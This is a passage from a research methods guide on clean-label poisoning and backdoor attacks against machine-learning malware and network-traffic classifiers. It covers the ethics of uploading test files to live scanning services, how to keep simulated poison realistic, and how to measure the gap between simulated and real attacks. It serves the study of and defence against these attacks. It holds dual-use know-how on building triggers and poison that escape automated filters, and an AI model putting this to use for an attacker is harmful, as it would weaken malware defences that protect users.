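The foundation and its board then wrote to the university, asking, among other things, for a full account of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. The researchers withdrew it. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they apologised for the extra work they had caused and promised to do better. They mentioned meeting the community's expectations as well as the requirements of their institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that approves research on people.

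The advisory board published its findings on 5 May. The Linux news site LWN explained in *The TAB report on the UMN affair* that the board had reviewed every known earlier change by the paper's authors that the kernel had accepted. The board recommended an internal review process for patches and a best-practices document written with researchers. Four days later, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed" and accepted the findings with one correction: the board had missed an email address from which a visiting student had sent four patches.

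The experiment used only five patches, but most of the work it caused came from checking everything else the same people had ever contributed, because the maintainers no longer knew what they could trust. The number of samples is therefore a poor guide to how much work an experiment will create for others. The missed address also suggests that it is hard for others to reconstruct an experiment afterwards, so researchers who upload anything should keep a complete record of every file and account from the beginning.

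The researchers were testing a review process, which is difficult when the reviewers know a test is coming. They could still have asked permission from senior people in the project who would not be reviewing the patches, just as a company's management can commission a break-in test without warning the staff.

Uploading a file to an automated scanning service would probably take up less of people's time than submitting a kernel patch. However, a reviewer has to approve a kernel patch before it reaches users, and maintainers can use the project's public history to undo it. An uploaded file becomes available to others immediately, with no public record of where it went.

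### What the main conferences require

Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. None of the four cited the Menlo Report until 2022, when USENIX Security and IEEE S&P also set up research ethics committees. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed attributed this partly to the Minnesota case, although one senior interviewee thought the case had only sped up a change already happening.

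USENIX Security required an ethics section in papers for its 2025 conference. This surprised many authors, and the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly for lacking the section. The rules have kept changing since.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Disclosure of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Mandatory appendix | As soon as the authors discover them, unless they make a convincing case for delay |
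| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged, no longer mandatory | The call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Mandatory field on the submission form, which may say "None" | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Mandatory appendix if the work raises ethical concerns | The call follows the 2026 USENIX policy |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional section | For serious vulnerabilities, disclosure or at least a plan for it |

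USENIX's guidelines for 2026 cover live tests in the most detail. Under these guidelines, authors should consider everyone the research might affect, and describe the harms they could not prevent as well as those they could. Researchers who test a live service without consent must first analyse how the test could harm its operator, including by using computing time and human effort or corrupting data, and how it could harm other users. They should look for ways to reduce even small risks by using other methods "even if these are more difficult to carry out" or by making the experiment smaller. They must also justify any breach of the service's terms.

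Under the guidelines, earlier experiments of the same kind also do not automatically justify another one, so a third group cannot justify its upload by citing the modified files that Lan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have already uploaded. Researchers might learn much less from its upload than from the earlier ones, while the risk stays the same.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's call for papers covers any interaction with live systems that the authors don't own. Its broad idea of harm includes wasting employees' time and upsetting or confusing the people who run or use a system. Authors who develop new attacks must also discuss how others could misuse them.

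These conferences do not treat a review board's approval as proof that a study is ethical. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* describes approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and the NDSS Symposium warns that a board's decision to exempt a study may not be enough. NDSS can also reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific merit, even though its ethics section is optional. USENIX made its ethics appendix voluntary for 2027, but its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) still tells reviewers to assess the ethics of every paper. USENIX expects established methods to need little discussion and expects authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks.

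All four leave the main decision to judgement. None bans live tests, sets a maximum number of uploads or states whose consent is enough. The 2026 USENIX guidelines accept that weighing harms and benefits may lead to a different answer from respecting individual rights. In that case authors should explain their choice, and the right decision is sometimes not to do the research. This flexibility is sensible, since no fixed number of uploads would suit every service, but it means that two committees could reach different verdicts on the same experiment.

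These rules are in some tension with what the conferences want from machine learning research. ACM CCS asks for attacks that could plausibly occur in practice, and both CCS and USENIX expect authors to explain how practical an attack is. A live test is an obvious way to convince a sceptical reviewer. But reviewers usually see the paper after the upload, so rejecting it can't get the files back. Hantke and colleagues mention proposals to register or review studies before they begin, which would suit upload experiments particularly well.

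### Choosing a setup

Researchers should first decide whether their question needs a live service or whether a lower level of test could answer it. A limited live test may be the only source of direct evidence for a claim about how current engines on a real platform label files. In that case, researchers should use the live test only for that step and do everything else offline.

Lan and colleagues note that an app can trigger antivirus engines without doing anything harmful when it runs, so testing false alarms does not require working malware. But uploading a harmless file can still cause damage through its label. If researchers upload an app they wrote themselves, any false alarm affects them rather than another developer. For a backdoor, they can choose a trigger that does not occur in real software. Using their own app makes the test less realistic, however, since engines may treat an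 unknown developer's app differently from a well-known one.

The number of files should depend on how precise the answer has to be. If about 60% of uploads get the intended label, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*), where *n* is the number of uploads.

| Uploads | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 percentage points |
| 120 | ±9 |
| 480 | ±4 |
| 1,920 | ±2 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many files. In the earlier example, where the attacker could build 900 files and the victim collected half of those with the intended label, going from 30 uploads to 120 is unlikely to change anyone's decision. With 30 uploads, the estimate of the poison reaching training would range from about 190 to 350 samples. Linear interpolation between the points on the earlier curves turns that into a success rate of 67% to 84% against model B and 5% to 20% against model A. This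 would already show that the attack is serious for model B and mostly fails against model A. Another 90 uploads would narrow the range for model B to between 74% and 83%.

This calculation assumes that the files succeed or fail independently. Thirty slightly different copies of one app may all match the same detection rule and so provide little more information than a single copy. Uploading 30 substantially different files is better than uploading several hundred variants of one app.

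Consent is harder to arrange because the operator of a scanning service can agree to a test on its own system, but not on behalf of antivirus vendors, their customers or people who download files later. Researchers can reduce the number of people affected by asking the operator to keep the test files out of the data it shares, but the test then leaves out the collection step and suits only questions about labels. If advance notice would change the result, researchers can ask permission from someone who has authority over the service but doesn't handle the files, and tell the others afterwards. Under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, researchers are generally expected to debrief people this way even after mild deception.

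People then need a way to recognise the files and remove them. A public comment on the service's website warns human readers, but an automated download may omit it. A mark inside the file stays with it when copied, but may alter the features or the engines' verdict. A published list of hashes avoids both problems if dataset builders check it. For datasets without hashes, the researchers could also publish the feature vectors so that others can search for matching rows.

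Removing the files early limits their spread, but it also limits what the test can measure. A test that withdraws its files after a week can record the engines' first verdicts, but not the labels the files would have received in a dataset with a 30-day wait before labeling, such as EMBER2024.

Finally, the researchers should decide in advance when to stop. They should stop once they have their answer. If all of the first 30 files get the intended label, the true rate is very probably above 90%, and further uploads would add little. They should also stop if the operator asks them to, if somebody else's software is wrongly flagged, or if a test file turns up in another group's data. In case none of these things happens, they should also set a date for removing the files. Writing the rules down before the first upload will make it harder to continue just because the results are interesting.

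### Disclosure and release

Researchers who find a weakness normally tell whoever can fix it before they tell the public. For poisoning, it may not be obvious who that is, because a weakness in how the industry labels files could involve a scanning platform, dozens of antivirus vendors and everyone who trains on their verdicts. The 2026 USENIX guidelines suggest that when many organisations are involved, researchers may do better to work through a coordinating body, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. There may also be no quick fix, because the remedy could be to change how people build datasets. In that case, delaying public disclosure indefinitely would leave dataset builders unaware of a risk they could partly reduce themselves.

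Deciding what to release is separate from deciding whether to run a live test. Even a pure simulation can produce code that would help an attacker, and researchers who ran a live test may be able to publish their results without releasing any files.

Releasing everything makes the work easiest to check and build on, but it also gives away a working tool for producing many varied samples, which Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered the expensive part of the attack. A public archive of poisoned files can also cause contamination if automated collectors find it.

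If researchers release only the feature vectors and labels, others can repeat the training experiments but can't directly build the files. They also can't check whether the files existed, worked or received the labels that the paper reports. Someone who reads only the released data therefore faces the same limits as someone evaluating a feature-space simulation.

Access on request lets other researchers examine the real files while keeping them from the general public. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and has to keep answering requests after the students who did the work have left. Requiring requests also tends to favour well-known institutions. Releasing no samples is the safest choice for a dangerous tool, but then readers have to take much of the paper on trust. The researchers can still publish summary figures. They can also publish the hashes of anything they uploaded once they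 have confirmed its removal, since until then the hashes would help people with access to the service find the files.

Conferences increasingly press authors to share their materials. USENIX Security warned in its *Ethics and open science policy* that it could reject papers, even after conditional acceptance, if authors did not share their materials publicly. In its 2027 call, it accepts adversarial risk as a reason to keep some materials private, and asks authors to let reviewers see them in confidence if possible. ACM CCS encourages partial, synthetic or redacted versions when authors can't release everything. For most poisoning studies, a reasonable compromise is to publish the training code and vectors, and give reviewers confidential access to the tool that modifies files.

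### What live evidence is worth

There is a serious case for live tests. A vendor that receives a simulated result can reply that its own filters would have caught the files, and an outsider cannot refute this. A list of files that the vendor's own product mislabelled last week is harder to dismiss, because the vendor can check it by looking up the files in its logs and finding out which rule failed. If criminals could discover the same weakness independently, leaving it untested also puts users at risk, and they never consented to that either.

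Simulation spares people who have not agreed to take part, leaves them nothing to clean up, and is easier than a live test for another laboratory to repeat. A simulated result can still prompt action if the vendor is willing to test its own pipeline. The vendor can keep poisoned files away from its customers and can see the labelling, filtering and training steps that outsiders can only guess at. Researchers should ask the vendor to run such a test before uploading anything in secret, although this works only if the vendor cooperates and lets them publish an embarrassing result.

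None of these ethical arguments makes a simulation more accurate. Researchers who decide not to upload files because the risk is too great make a defensible choice, but they still don't know what label the files would have received. In the running example, a labelling rate of 20% would put 90 samples into training, and the attack's success rate against model A would be about 3%. A labelling rate of 100% would put in 450 samples and raise the success rate to about 39%. Researchers who can't measure the labelling rate should report the whole range of success rates. If they write only that they simulated the attack for ethical reasons, readers may take the 90% from the original simulation as an estimate of the real danger.

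## Restricting simulated poison to vectors that real files can have

Researchers can study the first step of a poisoning attack, building the files, without sending anything to an outside service. They can even cover part of it inside a simulation, by using only poisoned vectors that a real file could have. Let *C* be the set of vectors that meet the researcher's restrictions, and let *R* again be the set that the real attacker can use. If *C* contains all of *R*, the earlier inequality gains a middle term:

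best attack within *R* ≤ best attack within *C* ≤ best attack over all vectors

The middle term is never higher than the last one and is often lower, so it gives a more useful upper bound.

The restrictions can be too loose or too strict. If *C* includes vectors that no file can have, the bound still holds but overstates the danger. If *C* leaves out vectors that real files can have, the result may no longer be a bound, and the simulation may understate the danger. Most practical choices of *C* make both errors.

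### Four constraints on real files

The standard account of what makes a modified file realistic comes from Pierazzi and colleagues, who developed it for evasion. The attacker starts with a file *z*, such as a malicious app, and applies a sequence of changes *T* to get a new file *T*(*z*). The new file must meet four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Symbol | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | 𝒯 | The attacker can actually make every change in the sequence |
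| Preserved semantics | Υ | The new file gives the same results as the old one in a chosen set of tests |
| Plausibility | Π | The new file looks genuine to a person who inspects it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Λ | Cleaning steps that the defender may apply before classification leave the new file unchanged |

The definition of preserved semantics relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Preprocessing includes cleaning steps such as deleting code that a program never uses. A file *T*(*z*) is robust to preprocessing if every cleaning step *A* in Λ leaves it unchanged, so that *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*).

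Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together and Ω for the constraints a researcher can express on feature vectors, such as a rule that certain features may only be added. Γ is usually stricter than Ω. For instance, a requirement that an app be about as large as ordinary apps cannot be included in Ω if the detector does not record size.

The account helps find weaknesses in published attacks. One earlier Android attack only added entries to the manifest. This kept the malware working, but a defender could undo the change by ignoring permissions that the app never uses. Another attack left traces that simple tools could find without any machine learning.

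Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, list "absent artifacts" where the original has robustness to preprocessing. This emphasizes whether the changes leave telltale traces, which may matter even more for poisoning, because hundreds of files made with one tool could all carry the same trace. The terminology hasn't settled, and McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) still use the original four constraints in *REPLICANT*, a study of Android evasion. The extended version also examines adversarial training, in which a defender retrains a model on evasive examples with their correct labels, and tests the Android attack on about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.

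### Side effects in a worked example

Since many files can share a vector and some vectors match no file, an attacker who has found a useful vector still has to find a file that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In software the attacker usually has to settle for a file whose vector is close to the desired one. If *x* is the original vector and δ is the intended change, the new file yields

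φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

where η is the vector of side effects.

Suppose a program is 10,000 bytes long. A feature extractor records whether the program contains version information (a block naming the product and its publisher), the file size, the number of sections and a normalised byte histogram. A real histogram would have 256 entries, one for each possible byte value, but this example has only three, for zero bytes (3,000 in this program), bytes that stand for readable text (2,000) and all other bytes (5,000).

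A researcher wants to change only the first feature from 0 to 1. Adding version information to the real file creates a new 2,500-byte section containing 500 zero bytes, 1,500 text bytes and 500 others.

| Feature | Original file | Intended vector | Vector of the real file | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has version information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size in bytes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 | +2,500 |
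| Number of sections | 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Share of zero bytes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Share of text bytes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.08 |
| Share of other bytes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

One intended change has altered all six features. The shares of zero bytes and other bytes fell, although the editor removed nothing, because each makes up only 20% of the new section, compared with 30% and 50% of the original file.

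The side effects also depend on the file. Adding the same section to a program ten times as large, with the same initial shares, raises the text share from 0.20 to only about 0.21, so a researcher can't measure η once and add it to every row.

Side effects matter in an evasion attack because they change the score of one file, but in a backdoor attack they can also change what the model learns. If a researcher writes the first feature into 500 benign rows, those rows have only that change in common. If the change is made in 500 real files, the model could also learn from the extra section or the higher text share. These side effects may strengthen the backdoor if the triggered malware has them too. But if the poisoned files are small and the malware is large, the model may have learned to rely on a rise in text share that is barely present in the malware.

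### When does a working attack exist?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove one condition that every successful evasion attack on a real file must meet, and a pair of conditions that together guarantee one. Suppose a classifier gives each class *i* a score *h*ᵢ(*x*) and chooses the class with the highest. For the class *t* that the attacker wants, define

*f*ₜ(*x*) = (highest score among the other classes) − *h*ₜ(*x*)

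The classifier assigns *x* to class *t* when *f*ₜ(*x*) is below zero. If a detector scores an app 0.6 for malicious and 0.4 for benign, then *f* for the benign class is 0.2, and the attacker has to lower *f* by more than 0.2.

The necessary condition is that some permitted change to the vector fools the classifier:

there is a δ such that δ ⊨ Ω and *f*ₜ(*x* + δ) < 0

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If no permitted change to the vector works, no valid change to the file will work either.

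To guarantee an attack, the attacker also needs to be able to turn every permitted change to the vector into exactly the same change in a real file:

for every δ such that δ ⊨ Ω, there is a *T* such that *T*(*z*) ⊨ Γ and φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ

An attacker who can set every pixel of an image independently comes close to meeting this requirement. Attackers can rarely change software features so freely, as the example with version information shows. But the requirement is much stronger than an attacker needs, since one suitable file is enough for one evasion. For most software, the theorems therefore don't settle whether such a file exists, and researchers have to search for one.

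The proof of the necessary condition assumes that Ω allows every vector change that a valid change to the file can produce. If a researcher excludes some of these changes from Ω, a failed search within Ω does not rule out a real attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues also point out that if the attacker has found the vector change that makes the classifier most confident in its mistake, turning that change into a real file can only lower that confidence or leave it the same. If the original change barely fooled the classifier, the side effects of making the file could raise or lower its confidence in the mistake.

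### Adapting the account to poisoning

These theorems concern one fixed classifier, but poisoning changes the classifier, and the change depends on all the poison together. The necessary condition must therefore apply to whole collections of vectors, which makes it equivalent to the inequality at the start of this section.

The constraints on files still apply, but they differ between the training files and the malware used later. For a backdoor attack with correct labels, they are roughly as follows.

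| Requirement | Benign file added to training | Malware carrying the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any file, or a new one | Malware that the attacker wants to use |
| Behaviour | Must stay harmless, but may not need to run | Must still do what the attacker wants |
| Trigger | Present after the victim's preprocessing | Present after the deployed detector's preprocessing |
| Label or verdict | The label source must call it benign | The poisoned model must call it benign |

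Poisoning is easier to simulate realistically than evasion because the attacker can start from any file. In the example, adding version information to the program and changing nothing else cannot produce the intended vector. But another program of 10,000 bytes might contain version information and have the same remaining values. That would be enough for poisoning, since a training example only needs a vector that some real file can have.

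A training file may not need to run, but some detectors use features recorded while a program executes, and a program that crashes immediately will not produce the intended values. Some label sources also run the files they examine. Researchers who drop the requirement that files run should check that nothing in the assumed pipeline depends on it.

A clean-label sample must also keep the properties that justify its label. An edit to a benign file must add nothing harmful and nothing that the label source would mistake for harmful. Even harmless text copied from malware can match an antivirus rule. A correctly labeled malicious file must stay malicious after the edit. If the edit disables the malware, the label is arguably wrong even if every antivirus engine still flags the file.

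The researcher should choose triggers only from combinations of feature values that are possible in both the benign files and the malware. An attacker can easily make a small benign program exactly 10,000 bytes, but can't shrink two megabytes of malware to that size without removing most of it. A simulation that writes this size into both feature vectors can show a successful backdoor that nobody could use.

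For poisoning, plausibility should apply to the whole batch of poisoned files. Nobody inspects tens of millions of training files by hand, so the poison mainly has to get past automated filters. These can compare files with one another, so five hundred files that each look ordinary may look suspicious together. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) lists several signals that earlier defences use, including anomalies in the data, shared directions in feature space and the way samples cluster.

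### Lists of editable features and increase-only rules

The simplest restriction is a list of features that the attacker may change. Pierazzi and colleagues provide the theoretical basis for this. An attacker who can make exact changes to some features in real files can safely confine the search to those features. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* takes this approach, selecting the features that most influence a clean model's predictions but keeping only those that meet its feasibility constraints. In one setting, Severi and colleagues similarly used only 17 editable features for malware files.

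A list of features the attacker can change works well if each one is independent of the others and of everything off the list. File size usually isn't independent, because almost any addition to a file changes it. Even if each listed feature can be changed on its own, some combinations may be impossible, for example when a file has room for either of two additions but not both. The list also reflects the editing tools available when it was written, so it may omit features that an attacker with a better tool could change.

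Increase-only rules let the researcher raise a feature's value but never lower it. They are a reasonable approximation for yes/no features such as Drebin's, because adding code to malware is less likely to break it than removing code it may need.

The increase-only rule fails badly for normalised features. In the example, adding a section lowered the share of zero bytes from 0.30 to 0.28, so the rule would reject the real file's vector. It would also accept a vector that raises the text share to 0.28 and keeps the other shares at 0.30 and 0.50, which no file can have because the shares total 1.08.

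Increase-only rules also make less sense for training files. The rules preserve the behaviour of an existing program, but a poisoned training file may not need to behave like any existing program. A researcher who applies them to both the poison and the malware may therefore simulate an attacker who is more limited than a real one.

### Dependencies between features

Researchers can correct the histogram by applying the change to the underlying quantities and recalculating everything that depends on them. In this example, they would store the byte counts (3,000, 2,000 and 5,000), add those of the new section (500, 1,500 and 500) and divide by the new total, which gives exactly the histogram of the real file. Other dependencies are rules, such as "if the app uses this protected function, it needs the matching permission" or "the number of writable sections can't exceed the number of sections".

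These rules are easy to explain and check, but somebody has to think of them all. That person has to understand both the file format and how the extractor behaves. For example, an extractor may stop counting after a fixed number of entries, or write a special value when it cannot read part of a file. Real files can then have vectors that look contradictory, and a rule based only on the file format would wrongly exclude them.

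### Bostani's constraints learned from data

Drebin has more than half a million possible features, too many for anyone to write down every dependency between them by hand. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, instead uses data to learn domain constraints, the restrictions that Android places on apps. The method looks for dependencies between features in existing apps and requires simulated changes to respect them.

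Bostani developed this for defence against evasion. Adversarial training needs many examples, and building a real app for each is slow. Generating plausible examples directly as vectors is more efficient and, Bostani argues, gives broader protection. The constraints can also help to detect adversarial examples, since a vector that breaks them may not come from a real app. Bostani distinguishes vectors that satisfy the constraints from examples that come from actual modified apps, and compares the two. A poisoning study needs to make the same distinction, because a vector can satisfy the learned rules even if no real file matches it.

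Suppose 3,000 apps in a dataset of 20,000 contain a call to the function that sends text messages, and 2,994 of those (99.8%) also request the permission for it. A program that accepts any dependency that holds in at least 99% of cases will learn that the call requires the permission. But six real apps break this rule, perhaps because the call is in a third-party library that the app never uses. An attacker can build another app that breaks it, and a simulation that enforces the rule will exclude that app.

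Rare features produce accidental rules even if the program accepts only dependencies without exceptions. If only five apps have a certain feature and all five also have a second, unrelated one, the program will treat the second as compulsory for any app with the first. Even if those five apps were a random sample, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With 3,000 apps and no exceptions, the limit would be about 0.1%. Neither limit applies to an attacker, who can build an app that ordinary developers would have no reason to make.

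Rules about pairs of features can also miss limits on larger combinations. For example, a single Android code file can refer to at most 65,536 methods (named blocks of code that an app can call). If three libraries each need 30,000 methods, with no overlap, any two fit in one file, so a program that examines only pairs will find no conflict. All three fit only if the developer splits the app across several code files.

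In a poisoning attack, the data from which the program learns the constraints may already contain poison. If enough poisoned apps share an unusual combination of features, the program may learn that the combination is normal or even required. In a simulation, the researcher can avoid this by learning the constraints before adding any poison. A defender with a contaminated collection can't be sure of learning them from clean data.

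Other factors besides realism also affect the result. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, criticise earlier research for examining factors such as the realism and confidence of adversarial examples in isolation. A poisoning study that compares restricted with unrestricted poison should therefore repeat the comparison for more than one model and feature set, because the restriction may make a large difference to a model that depends on a few hard-to-edit features and very little to another.

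### Code fragments with known feature effects

Researchers can start with changes that somebody has already made to a real file and record what each one does, rather than asking which vectors are possible. Pierazzi and colleagues extracted working code fragments from benign Android apps, up to five for each of the 500 features that most strongly suggested a benign app to the classifier. They put each fragment into a minimal app and ran the extractor on the app, which gave them a vector *r* that included the fragment's side effects.

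For yes/no features, they could then estimate the modified app's vector by taking 1 wherever the original app's vector *x* or the fragment's vector *r* has a 1, written *x* ∨ *r*. The toy app from the first section had the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose a fragment that reads the contacts also reads the phone's identifier, so its vector is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The estimate is then (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). A simulation that changed only the second entry would give (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which this fragment can't produce.

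To keep the apps inconspicuous, they also barred any fragment from adding more than one new permission or any permission that Android classifies as dangerous. After choosing the fragments, they built the real app and checked that the classifier still got it wrong. Both steps succeeded for every malicious app that their software could process. They left out apps on which the underlying program-analysis tool crashed, because they attributed those failures to the prototype and not to the method. This is fair for judging the method, but an estimate of how many files an attacker could build today should count the crashes as failures.

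McFadden and colleagues describe the available fragments as a capability set, a finite collection of changes whose effects the attacker can observe. They separate it from the strategy, which determines which changes to use. Many earlier studies introduced a new capability set and a new strategy together, so readers could not tell which had improved the results. McFadden and colleagues gave all the attacks they compared the same capability set. Poisoning studies could do the same, since one poisoning method may appear stronger than another only because it had more features to edit.

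The method has several weaknesses. A fragment's effect in a minimal app may differ from its effect in a large one, where the build process may rename or merge parts of the code. Two fragments may conflict, and McFadden and colleagues' program rules out conflicting choices in advance. Taking the larger of two entries also works only for yes/no features. For the byte histogram, the researcher would have to store the fragment's byte counts and recalculate the shares for each file.

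A more basic problem is that the collection of fragments is never complete. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors to resist attacks that used one capability set, and found that the protection weakened as the attacker gained capabilities the defender had not used in training. Every vector in such a simulation may be realistic, but a better-equipped attacker could reach realistic vectors that the simulation omits. This evidence comes from evasion attacks, but the same gap could affect a defence tested only against poison made from a fixed set of fragments.

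### Poisoning network flows with real connections

Network traffic gives a clear example of dependencies because its features are often totals and averages. A monitoring tool logs details of each connection, such as its duration and the amount of data sent in each direction. A program then combines the log entries from a short period into one feature vector, and a classifier uses the vector to predict whether the traffic is malicious or which application produced it.

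Suppose that one such period contains 20 connections that sent 40,000 bytes in total, an average of 2,000, and a researcher wants the trigger to include 25 connections. Changing only the count would give an impossible result, because 25 connections averaging 2,000 bytes would send 50,000 bytes in total, not 40,000. If an attacker really added five connections of 1,000 bytes each, the total would rise to 45,000 and the average would fall to 1,800, even though, as with the histogram, the attacker only added something.

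In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues dealt with this for clean-label backdoor attacks by working back from the vector to the connections. They used model explanation methods to find influential features and worked out values that would make a good trigger. They then searched existing traffic for a period whose vector was close to those values, and took the connections that had produced it. When they inserted these connections into other traffic and recalculated the features, the poisoned vectors had consistent totals and averages.

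This gives the researcher less control over the vector. The existing period is only close to the ideal trigger, and the connections also add their other properties to the vector. Because these side effects are present in the poisoned data, the researcher can now measure their influence on training. Severi, Boboila and colleagues also looked for less conspicuous triggers. In one case, they used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another, to generate connections resembling ordinary traffic.

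Connections taken from real traffic are better evidence than generated ones, because the generating model learns the dependencies between features from data and can make the same errors as Bostani's constraints. For instance, if the model has not learned the link between a connection's duration and the amount of data it transfers, it might pair values that no connection on that network could achieve.

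A log entry summarizes many packets, the small units in which computers send data. Even copying a real entry does not show that an attacker could repeat the connection. The attacker can choose what to send, but the amount of data sent back depends on the server, and the duration depends partly on the speed of the network. Editing logs therefore tests the step from log to vector but assumes the step from packets to log. Sending the traffic over an isolated network and letting the monitoring tool write the entries could test that earlier step.

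### Checks that reveal impossible vectors

Whatever method researchers use, they can run simple checks on the finished poison. These checks need only the vectors and a description of the features, so other people can run them on published data. The rows below are invented.

| Check | Row that fails | Why no real input could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Byte shares of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.50 | They total 1.08 instead of 1 |
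| Whole numbers | A text share of 0.20005 in a file of 10,000 bytes | The file would contain 2,000.5 text bytes |
| Counts | 25 connections to 30 different addresses | Each connection goes to one address |
| Averages | A mean of 1,800 bytes and a maximum of 1,500 | A mean can't exceed the maximum |
| Derived values | 25 connections, 45,000 bytes and a mean of 2,000 | The mean should be 1,800 |
| Allowed values | 0.48 for a yes/no question | The extractor writes only 0 or 1 |

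The check on sums also suits MaMaDroid, an Android detector whose features are probabilities of moving from one group of function calls to another.

The last error in the table can be hard to see because researchers often rescale features before training. Suppose 20% of apps request a certain permission. The mean of that feature is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, 0 becomes −0.5 and 1 becomes 2. A value of 0.7 in a poisoned row looks ordinary because it lies between these two, but it converts back to 0.48, and the original feature can only be 0 or 1. Researchers should reverse any rescaling before they run the checks.

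Researchers should also try the checks on clean rows first. Computers round decimal numbers, so the shares in a real histogram may add up to 0.9999999, and a check that requires exactly 1 will reject real files. An extractor may record −1 when it can't read a value, in which case a ban on negative numbers would be wrong. If any clean row fails, researchers need to find out whether the check or the data is at fault before using the check on poison.

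Repairing the rows that fail can damage the attack. Dividing the shares 0.30, 0.28 and 0.50 by 1.08 makes them add up to 1, but it lowers the text share from 0.28 to about 0.26, which removes the trigger if 0.28 was part of it. Searching for the poison again with the restriction in place is better. The report should also state how many of the original rows failed, because the first success rate depended partly on them.

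Each of these checks catches only one kind of mistake, so a row that passes them all may still match no file. The conclusive test is to produce a file and run the extractor on it.

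## Checking simulated results against real files

Building a real file from a poisoned vector shows whether the vector is possible, but not how much weaker the attack becomes. A model trained on vectors from real files may learn something different from one trained on simulated vectors. The most direct way to measure the difference is to train a model on each set and compare the results.

### A paired test

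The researcher draws a random subset of the poisoned vectors from a finished simulation in which every poisoned vector came from a known file. The subset has to be random because the files that are easiest to build may also be unusually strong or weak poison. The researcher then tries to build a real file for each vector in the subset and runs the feature extractor on the files that result.

Next, the researcher trains the model once on the edited vectors and once on the vectors of the built files. Everything else stays the same, including the clean data, the training-test split, the number of attempted samples and the random seed (which fixes random choices such as a neural network's starting weights). The researcher repeats the comparison with several seeds and reports the average difference in attack success, with its uncertainty.

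The researcher counts samples that could not be built as attempts that added no poison. If the simulation edited existing benign rows, the researcher restores the original row for each failure, which keeps the two training sets the same size. Equal sizes also help the pairing, because a program may shuffle 599,920 rows quite differently from 600,000 even with the same seed.

Severi and colleagues argue that an attacker whose file can't be built could try another one, because Windows programs are plentiful enough to replace those that fail. A researcher may therefore replace failed files too, but should report how many attempts it took. The argument is weaker for the malware that later carries the trigger, since an attacker usually wants to hide a particular program.

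The comparison also needs an unpoisoned model, because a trigger made of harmless-looking features can get malware past it even without poisoning. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-feature trigger chosen by one of Severi and colleagues' methods. It got almost 99% of Android malware past an unpoisoned neural network, and adding ten poisoned apps to the training data slightly reduced that figure. Without this control, a researcher could mistake evasion for successful poisoning, especially with real files, whose side-effect features may also look harmless.

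The result applies only to the number of samples in the subset. If the researcher builds 400 files, both models should train on 400 attempted samples. The difference between the models may be larger or smaller at 6,000 samples. At five minutes per file, building 400 files would take one machine about 33 hours.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose a researcher has simulated 2,000 poisoned vectors and draws 400 at random to build as real files. Sixty can't be built because the original program is already larger than the trigger requires. Another 20 come out too damaged for the extractor to read. That leaves 320 usable files.

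The researcher also has 500 malicious test programs, all of which the clean model detects. The researcher can add the trigger to 400 of them without breaking them, and the other 100 count as failures for the attacker. Two intermediate runs help show where the attack loses strength.

| Poison in training | Triggered malware | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 400 edited vectors | 500 edited vectors | 80% |
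| The edited vectors of the 320 samples that could be built | 500 edited vectors | 74% |
| The vectors of the 320 built files | 500 edited vectors | 61% |
| The vectors of the 320 built files | 400 working files and 100 failures | 46% |

The total gap is 34 percentage points. Failed builds account for 6 points, side effects in the training files for 13, and the difference between edited and real malware for 15. This breakdown depends partly on the order of the runs. For example, side effects in the training files may do less damage once the malware has the same side effects.

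The percentages are averages over five seeds. These are the results for the first and last rows:

| Seed | Simulation | Real files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| 2 | 86% | 51% | 35 points |
| 3 | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| 4 | 83% | 46% | 37 points |
| 5 | 78% | 46% | 32 points |

The differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval is 34 ± 2.776 × 2/√5, or about 31.5 to 36.5 points. Comparing the two averages without pairing the runs would give a margin of about 6 points instead of 2.5, because the attack does better with some seeds in both columns.

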